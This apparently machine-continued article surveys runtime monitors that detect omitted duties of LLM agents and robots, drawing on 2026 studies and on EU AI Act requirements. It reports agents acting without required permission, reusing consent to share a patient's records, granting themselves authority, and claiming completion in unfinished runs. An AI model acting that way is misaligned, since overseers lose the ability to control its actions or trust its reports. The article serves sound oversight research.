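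Duties to communicate are harder to check because the monitor has to interpret what messages mean. If an agent must tell a customer that a refund will take ten days, the log contains the email's recipient and full text, but the monitor still has to decide whether the text informs the customer of the delay. In other cases, it may have to decide whether a reply such as "fine, but keep the 2019 folder" approves a particular deletion.

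### Duties before and after an action

A *prior duty* is something an agent must do before a given action, such as getting approval before deleting a file. A *subsequent duty* is something it must do after the action, such as notifying the security officer after installing software.

| | Prior duty | Subsequent duty |
|---|---|---|
| When the omission is certain | When the later action occurs | When the deadline passes |
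| What the monitor has to remember | What has already happened | What the agent still owes, and by when |
| Whether blocking a call can prevent it | Yes, by holding back the later action | No, because the agent has to do something more |

*Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example of a prior duty. A customer-service agent looks up an order and finds that the customer has not yet sent the item back. The agent then checks the returns policy, and the monitor records a pending obligation to verify receipt of the item before issuing a refund. When the agent tries to issue the refund without verifying receipt, the monitor blocks the call. The monitor needs no timer because the agent has not omitted the duty until it attempts the refund.

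With a subsequent duty, the log looks faultless just after the installation and can stay that way indefinitely. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the end of the agent's session as the deadline. A rule that requires a response to every trigger remains "active" after a trigger and becomes "fail" if the session ends without the response. While the agent is running, the monitor blocks only calls that make a violation permanent, so an agent could pass every live check and still fail the final one. The end of the session is also the wrong deadline for a notice due within the hour or a report due in two weeks.

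Some tools support only duties that must be met before an action. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE, which applies Datalog rules to agents, can require a past condition but not a follow-up action.

### Replaying recorded agents through MonPoly

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested prior duties on existing records, without running any agents. Most of the records came from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains runs in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, sometimes while under attack. The team used 6,803 of these runs, all by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

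The team wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval, consent or confirmation earlier in the run before the agent does one of the following:

- deletes or cancels something
- switches off a protection
- moves money
- sends or shares data
- changes a setting or operates a device

The rules are written in the first-order temporal logic that MonPoly accepts. On the STAC records, MonPoly, its verified counterpart VeriMon and the separately developed monitor DejaVu all flagged the same 347 chains.

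| Records | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo runs in which the attack succeeded | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

We can learn little about approvals from these figures, because the team found none in the AgentDojo records and only six in STAC. The condition "no earlier approval" was therefore almost always true, and each rule amounted to "the agent did something risky". In the banking runs, where ordinary tasks also involve payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of runs without an attack. Under a literal reading of the rules, the warnings about ordinary runs were also correct, since nobody had approved the payments separately. They were false alarms only if the user's original request counts as approval.

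In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In the benchmark τ-bench, by contrast, agents converse with simulated customers. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs, the customer gives permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate.

### Why an approval must name its object

If a user approves a payment of €20 to a plumber, a rule that requires only "an earlier approval" will accept every later payment in the run. Kekatos and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their program recognised approvals by keywords in tool names, and the keyword "ack", for "acknowledge", also matched "slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and stopped all the rules from reporting violations for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a smaller matching error raised the detection rate in AgentDojo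 from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The team then made two of the rules depend on who the recipient was. The payment rule triggered a warning only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, and the email rule only if the recipient had not appeared in the user's contacts or similar records.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Runs without an attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
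| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any email or other sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The last column covers only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. When the team pooled runs from many models, the payment rule dropped its warning in 75 of 700 ordinary banking runs and added no new warnings.

Checking that a payee is familiar is only a substitute for checking that the payment was approved. The team proposes that an approval should name the exact payee and amount, but could not test this because their records contained no approvals. They did test a rule that the monitor should accept a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, because an outsider can write text that resembles account data. This rule protected the monitor from the planted text they tried, with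 no change in detection or false alarms.

A case in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) supports the proposal. An agent helping a patient get a mobility scooter asked for and received consent to contact the patient's primary care office. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, citing the same consent. The logged consent would have satisfied a rule that required "consent before sharing records", so only a rule that matched the consent to the clinic could have detected the omission.

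### Obligations attached to permissions

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a system called AgenticRei for subsequent duties. A policy engine outside the language model decides whether to permit each call, and a permission can carry an obligation with it. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's machines but must then notify the chief information security officer (CISO):

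1. The agent tries to install a program. AgenticRei intercepts the call and reduces it to three parts: who is acting, what the action is and what it affects.
2. The policy engine finds a permission for the installation, with the duty to notify the CISO attached.
3. An obligation manager registers the duty and a deadline before the agent receives the result of its call.
4. The installation goes ahead, and the agent receives the result together with a reminder of the duty.
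5. If the agent notifies the CISO in time, it has fulfilled the obligation. If the deadline passes first, the manager escalates the matter.

The agent can ignore the reminder, but it can't stop the manager from registering the duty. Registering the duty gives the monitor the memory that Mirani's Datalog program lacked.

A policy can also waive an obligation. For example, a payments agent has to report certain large transactions to the US authorities within 15 days, unless the other party is exempt. A separate priority rule makes the exemption override the duty, which avoids the ambiguity of a chain of "unless" clauses. However, the published policy mentions the 15-day deadline only in a comment, so someone has to enter it in the obligation manager separately.

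In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent passing data between programs. Joshi and colleagues do not report how often agents fulfilled their obligations, and they leave open what should count as proof of fulfillment. A call to send_email shows that a message went to the CISO, but not that it named the right program. They suggest a signed receipt from the CISO's own system, which would prove delivery. An automatic receipt, however, would not show that the message was accurate.

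Another option is to work out the follow-up duties before the first action takes place. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) does this for an in-car assistant. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open. If the assistant drafts only a call to turn on the air conditioning, a program simulates the result and finds that the assistant must also make two calls, one to close each window. The program returns the draft with those calls written out, and nothing happens in the car until the assistant has revised it.

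On 30 hidden test tasks with three attempts each, the assistant succeeded at least once on 80.0%, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded all three times on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%, a difference of one task. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, a long wait for a simple request such as cooling the car. The assistant did worst on ambiguous requests. As Bouchekir and colleagues explain, code can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

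### Combining checks of place, time and text

Some duties depend on several kinds of information at once. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, use the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. It may share a casualty's record only with approved facilities, and only with authority for that casualty. Three monitors check each call:

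- The spatial monitor uses a map of locations and computer systems to determine whether the record could reach a system outside the approved group.
- The temporal monitor looks for a recent authorisation that names both this casualty and this recipient.
- The textual monitor searches free text for personal details in documents without a confidentiality marking.

The overall verdict is the worst of the three verdicts. Because the textual monitor only matches words from a fixed list, it can report a presumed violation but not a definite one. The system first tries every call on a copy of its simulated world, and carries it out only if the verdict allows it.

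The team tested this on two simulated missions, each with nine harmful and nine harmless scripted runs. On its strictest setting, the combined monitor stopped every harmful run and refused no calls in the harmless ones. The best pair of monitors missed a third of the harmful runs. With only nine harmless runs per mission, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 30%. A larger randomised test, with 400 runs per mission, also had no false positives, which lowers that upper limit to about 2%. But the team designed all these runs around its own rules.

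The monitor was more disruptive when a small language model controlled the agent. In 12 episodes without an attack, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode. Some refusals may have been correct, and the agent could try another route, but a monitor with no false positives on scripted runs can still disrupt an agent in use.

All the rules refer to the past or the present, so the system handles prior duties but not subsequent ones. For instance, an urgent casualty should leave within an hour. The monitor checks this at launch, so it detects a late departure but not a flight that never takes off. The team acknowledges that the system can't express a duty such as getting the casualty to a surgical facility.

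Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a claim of assurance depends on three conditions:

- The rules must state the correct obligations.
- Every consequential action must pass through the monitor. The team discovered three tools that could store a record without triggering the spatial check, and added a test that tries every tool of this kind.
- The evidence that a duty has been met must come from someone entitled to provide it. The agent was originally able to grant itself the authority it needed. The log now records who granted each authority, and the agent's own grants do not count.

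### How often agents skip required steps

Several benchmarks from 2026 check the steps an agent takes as well as its final result. BABA-Bench contains 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care. Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They achieved all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%), most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 81.6% of its runs, but it both completed the case and followed every rule in only 52.5%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an earlier study cited by Vasudevan and colleagues, found hidden procedural violations in 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench.

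Telling agents the rule did not reliably prevent permission failures, which occurred in 29% of runs in which the agent opened the guide to consent and 39% of the others. Of the 717 final summaries in which agents clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from unfinished runs, so a monitor should not accept an agent's statement as proof that it has fulfilled a duty.

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks generated from procedure manuals, including manuals for airlines and shops. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a missing call rather than a wrong one. One run can fail several checks, so this is not the share of runs with an omission. *TraceDance* (2026) reports a similar weakness in nine models, which usually produced well-formed calls but struggled to carry out the checks required before continuing.

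In programming, the missing step is often a security measure that nobody explicitly requested. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines coding runs that passed their functional tests.

| Model | Runs with an unfulfilled safety duty | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 56.9% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.6% | 33.5% |

Another language model assigned these labels, and the boundary between them is not always clear. A login feature that never rejects expired sessions could count as a missing safeguard or as a badly written feature.

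The same team built ObligationBench to test whether language models can detect such omissions. Half of its 240 recorded runs contain at least one unfulfilled duty. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the missing actions and gave a warning on 21% of the runs that had none. If one run in ten left a duty undone, about two-thirds of the model's warnings would be false. Three models built specifically to guard agents found at most 5.6% of the missing actions.

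The models also found a smaller share of duties in longer runs and in runs with more unfulfilled duties. Averaged over five models, the share fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the earliest duty to 25% when more than sixteen did. It was 58% for runs with one unfulfilled duty and 24% for runs with five. A monitor with an explicit list of obligations would not have this problem, but it can list only duties that someone has written down, whereas these models had to infer duties from the task.

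Feng and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 58% of the missing actions and gave a false warning on 11% of clean runs. When a coding agent tried to finish, the trained model returned a list of what was still missing, and the agent could continue working. This raised the share of tasks the agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

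## What the monitor can and cannot guarantee about safety

A monitor for omitted obligations can offer a strong guarantee if several conditions hold:

- The rules state every obligation correctly and do not conflict.
- The monitor receives every trigger and every condition that an exception depends on.
- The log contains an action if and only if the system performed it.
- Every obligation has a deadline.
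- The clock is accurate and never stops.
- The monitor's code is correct and keeps running.

The monitor then reports every omission within a known delay and raises no false alarms.

Engineers can calculate the delay. Let r be the longest time a log entry takes to arrive, p the interval between the monitor's runs, and c the time one run takes. After the deadline, the monitor has to wait for r, because the record of a last-second call may still be on its way. The next run starts within p and finishes after c. If the obligation has a time limit d, the report comes no later than this long after the trigger:

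d + r + p + c

For the care robot's four-minute rule, suppose entries arrive within 10 seconds, and the monitor runs every 5 seconds and takes 1 second to run. The monitor will then report a missing emergency call at most 4 minutes and 16 seconds after the fall.

The consequences of a broken condition vary:

| What goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | No rule covers a resident who is choking | No warning |
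| A rule is wrong | Someone typed 40 minutes instead of 4 | A warning 36 minutes late |
| Two rules conflict | One requires an open window and the other forbids it | A warning whatever the robot does |
| The monitor misses a trigger | The resident falls in a room without sensors | No warning |
| The log lacks an action | The phone fails to record a call | A false alarm |
| The log contains an action that never happened | The robot logs a call that did not connect | No warning |
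| An obligation has no deadline | The rule is just "call support" | No warning |
| The clock stops | It still shows 12:03 an hour later | No warning |
| The monitor crashes | It runs out of memory | No warning |

### Why silence is not proof of safety

In six of these nine cases the monitor sends no alert, just as when the robot has done everything right. A regular "still running" message would reveal the crash, but not the fall in a room without sensors.

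A lack of warnings is more informative when the monitor also reports how many obligations it inferred. Suppose two care homes each go a month without a warning. In one home, the monitor inferred 300 obligations and found them all fulfilled. In the other, it inferred none because nobody had connected the fall detector, so that home has learned nothing about its robot.

Even in the first home, a month without warnings shows less than it might seem to. Suppose the monitor detects 80% of omissions, and that omissions occur independently. If the robot omitted 1.2% of its obligations, there would still be about a 5% chance of a month without warnings. The month is therefore good evidence that the omission rate is below about one in 80, which isn't very reassuring for emergency calls. Engineers could check the 80% figure by staging falls with the robot's phone switched off and counting how often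 the monitor detects the missed call.

### Following the rules and being safe

A monitor that met every condition would establish only that the system followed its rules. Similarly, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) notes that a certificate from a formal proof covers only the properties in the specification, and only under its stated assumptions.

A system can follow every rule and still be dangerous, and some violations endanger no one, as when a car crosses a solid line to give a fallen cyclist more room. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes a camera drone that fails and falls to the ground once every thousand hours. The aircraft isn't safe by certification standards, but flying it may be safe if it stays over unpopulated areas. A monitor of the drone's other duties could give the same verdicts over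 an empty field and a crowded square.

Rules that consist only of prohibitions have another weakness, which Gopinath describes with two sets of behaviours. L_max contains everything the system may do, and L_min contains everything it must be able to do. The behaviours of the actual system should lie between them:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

Without L_min, a care robot that refused every task would pass. But L_min requires only that the robot *can* call for help, not that it does so whenever someone falls. Gopinath notes that guaranteeing a response requires further conditions. An obligation with a deadline is one, since it applies every time its trigger occurs.

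A robot could still avoid many of its obligations by avoiding their triggers. If it never leaves its charging dock, it will never detect a fall in the bedroom, so it will never be required to call for help. Rule writers can prevent this by adding obligations whose triggers the robot doesn't influence, such as a duty to check on the resident every two hours.

### Why detection is not prevention

The guarantee concerns reports, and a report that a deadline has passed comes too late to meet it. Consider a car that must stop at a red light. It is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

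13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 m

If the monitor and the brakes together take half a second to respond, the car travels another 7 metres first. The total is 23 metres, and a later warning cannot stop the car in time:

| Where the monitor detects the problem | Speed at the stop line | Where the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m before the line | 0 | At the line |
| 16 m before the line | 33 km/h | 7 m past the line |
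| At the line | 50 km/h | 23 m past the line |

The legal duty is to stop at the line, but a monitor that is meant to prevent the violation has to check an earlier duty, which is to be braking by 23 metres before the line. The distance depends on the speed and the road:

| Speed | Braking | Travel in half a second | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m/s² | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | 10.0 m |
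| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23.0 m |
| 70 km/h | 6 m/s² | 9.7 m | 31.5 m | 41.2 m |
| 50 km/h, slippery road | 3 m/s² | 6.9 m | 32.2 m | 39.1 m |

How early a warning must arrive also depends on the response time. On a dry road, a remote operator who needed two seconds to respond would have to receive the warning 44 metres before the line. The SLEEC@run.time enforcer's average delay of 76 milliseconds would account for only about one metre.

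"Braking" needs a definition too, because a car that touches its brakes lightly at 23 metres will still run the light. At speed v and distance s from the line, the car must decelerate by at least v²/2s to stop in time. At 50 km/h and 23 metres, that is 4.2 metres per second squared. The monitor should therefore step in when the car has reached the critical distance and is braking less hard than this. Like the school-bus rule, this one needs an exception for a car that is already too close to stop.

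The earlier duty will sometimes produce a warning about a car that was going to stop anyway, such as one that would have braked very hard at the last moment. This should be rare in ordinary driving, because a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, has to start 32 metres before the line and so is already slowing when the monitor checks.

Schirmer and colleagues describe an aviation architecture from the standards body ASTM International that connects detection to a response. A safety monitor checks a complex control function and switches to a simpler recovery function when it detects a violation. Engineers need strong evidence that the recovery function works, and they have to show that the monitor and the recovery function cover all the critical tasks. If the danger comes from an omission, the recovery function has to perform the missing action, which for the car means braking.

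Schirmer and colleagues also give examples of aircraft duties with deadlines. One experimental aircraft had to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. Another requirement is that the monitor must observe an increase in altitude within three seconds of the system commanding one. A check with such a short deadline can reveal that an aircraft isn't responding to its controls while there is still time to act.

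### Choosing which omissions to monitor

Engineers can look for dangerous omissions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, divides it into four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they model who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Fourth, they ask what could cause it to be unsafe.

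The third step uses four categories, one of which is a control action *not provided* when it is needed. For the care robot's emergency call, they might yield the following:

| Category | Unsafe case | What the monitor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The robot makes no call after a fall | The obligation to call |
| Provided when it causes harm | The robot calls although the user has refused | A prohibition on calling |
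| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot calls after five minutes | The deadline for the call |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot hangs up before giving the address | Whether support received the address |

The failure in the last row would be easy to miss, because a monitor that checks only whether a call was made would count the obligation as fulfilled even though no ambulance could find the user.

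The fourth step helps engineers decide whether a monitor would be useful. The robot might fail to call because its software finished another task first, because its phone had no signal, or because its fall detector missed the fall. If the detector missed the fall, a second sensor would be more useful than a monitor that relies on the same detector.

STPA starts from possible harm instead of from existing rules, so it can reveal obligations that the rule writers never considered. But it depends on the analysts' model. If they leave the robot's phone out of the model, they won't ask what happens when the robot fails to use it.

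A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. It can also show what to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, observe that such an argument rests on predictions that may prove false after deployment. For each claim, they ask what could undermine it in operation, then specify what to monitor, how to judge the results, and what result should trigger a response.

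Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of a driverless car. One claim is that its object detector meets a safety requirement. Poor performance on the road would undermine this claim, so the operator should count missed detections across the whole fleet. Another claim is that the test vehicle was similar enough to the real one. A later change to the vehicle could undermine that claim, so the operator should monitor change reports. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such procedures as runtime monitors, even though no sensor is involved. Engineers should re-examine their earlier evidence after changes like the software release that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses.

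Engineers could use the same method on the conditions behind the omission monitor's guarantee:

| Claim | What would undermine it | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects nearly all falls | A carer finds a resident on the floor and the monitor has no record of a fall | Carers' reports of falls |
| The log of calls is complete | The support centre received a call that the log lacks | Differences between the two logs |
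| The rules cover everything the robot does | The robot gets a new task | Changes to the robot's software and duties |

These checks matter because engineers can't detect most of these failures from the monitor's own output. The method's main limitation is that engineers can only plan for challenges they foresee.

### What a verified monitor proves

The monitor's code must be correct, and this is one of the few conditions that a mathematical proof can largely settle. Mistakes do happen, such as the queue error in the published algorithm for R2U2. For VeriMon, Zingg and colleagues present two theorems, both checked with the proof assistant Isabelle.

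One theorem guarantees that, for each point in the log that VeriMon has evaluated, it returns all the combinations of values that satisfy the formula, and no others. If the formula describes patients whom the robot failed to wake in time, VeriMon lists exactly those patients. The other theorem guarantees that VeriMon will evaluate every point in the log once it has read enough later entries.

Both theorems require every "eventually" to have an upper time limit, as in MonPoly, and the times in the log must never go backwards and must eventually pass every bound. The progress theorem is stated in terms of log entries, not seconds, so it still holds if the log stops and VeriMon, like MonPoly, therefore never reports a missing call.

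Verification can also help find mistakes in other tools. While working on VeriMon, Zingg and colleagues discovered a problem in how the monitor DejaVu handles variable names in recursive formulas.

Schirmer and colleagues describe RTLola, a monitoring language whose tools can calculate in advance how much memory a monitor will need, which removes one cause of crashes. When RTLola translates a specification into Rust code, it also adds annotations that let a verification tool check that the code matches the specification.

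None of these proofs shows that the formula expresses what the rule writers meant. If an engineer gives VeriMon a formula that misstates a chain of exceptions, it will report the wrong omissions. The proofs also don't cover the sensors, the programs that deliver the log or the computer that runs the monitor. Gopinath similarly treats the match between a formal model and its implementation, including its effects on the outside world, as needing separate proof.

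### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its main demands on *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It also moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so most of the requirements will apply to machines through the EU's machinery law.

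| System | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the machinery law |
| Road vehicles | Through future vehicle rules, with no fixed date |

The requirements therefore apply to a care robot from August 2028, whether it counts as a medical device or a machine. Under the Act, a type of system already on the market by the time the requirements apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

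Four articles of the Act are relevant to monitoring: Article 12 on records, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on organisations that use a system, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The European Commission publishes the text online.

| Article | What it requires | What an omission monitor could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks | A timed verdict on each obligation |
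| 14 | People can monitor the system, detect anomalies, override it and stop it safely | A warning that an action is overdue |
| 26 | The user organisation monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months, and suspends use and informs the authorities if it may pose a risk | Evidence of when to suspend use |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | The omission rate for each software version |

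The postponement doesn't cover Article 72, but that article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which the Regulation did postpone. Article 72 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

### Would a monitor count as evidence of compliance?

An omission monitor would provide useful evidence for all four articles, but none of them requires one, and having one would not be enough to comply with any of them. The people who designed the robot's rules set the four-minute rule, not the AI Act. A record of prompt emergency calls therefore shows that the robot behaves as its provider intended, but not that the provider identified the right risks or gave staff adequate means of oversight.

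For Article 12, the provider should keep the underlying events as well as the warnings. If someone later discovers a mistake in a rule, engineers will need those events to run the corrected rule and find omissions that the monitor missed.

Article 14 also requires providers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Staff could rely too much on a monitor in the same way and treat the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. The stop button that the article describes is little help with an omission, such as a robot's failure to call an ambulance, because stopping the robot doesn't perform the missing action.

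The organisation using the monitor must also be set up to respond to its warnings. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, lists the evidence of human oversight as a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The monitor can supply the trigger and part of the record, but the care home has to supply the rest. aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, an unofficial engineering guide, gives dashboard warnings as one example of how a person could monitor a system under Article 14.

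The monitor might itself fall under the Act. The 2026 Regulation's definition of a safety component includes components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which fits a monitor for missed emergency calls well. The Regulation's new list of AI technologies also includes rule-based and knowledge-based systems. It is less clear whether a small Datalog program counts as an AI system, but a provider should not assume that it doesn't.

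Mirani points out that the Act does not explain how providers should check that their systems comply. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill much of this gap, because a system that meets them is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, but they are still in development. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards organisations are writing them. For now, a provider that wants to rely on an omission monitor has to explain in its own documentation which obligations the monitor covers, how often it misses an omission and who responds to its warnings.
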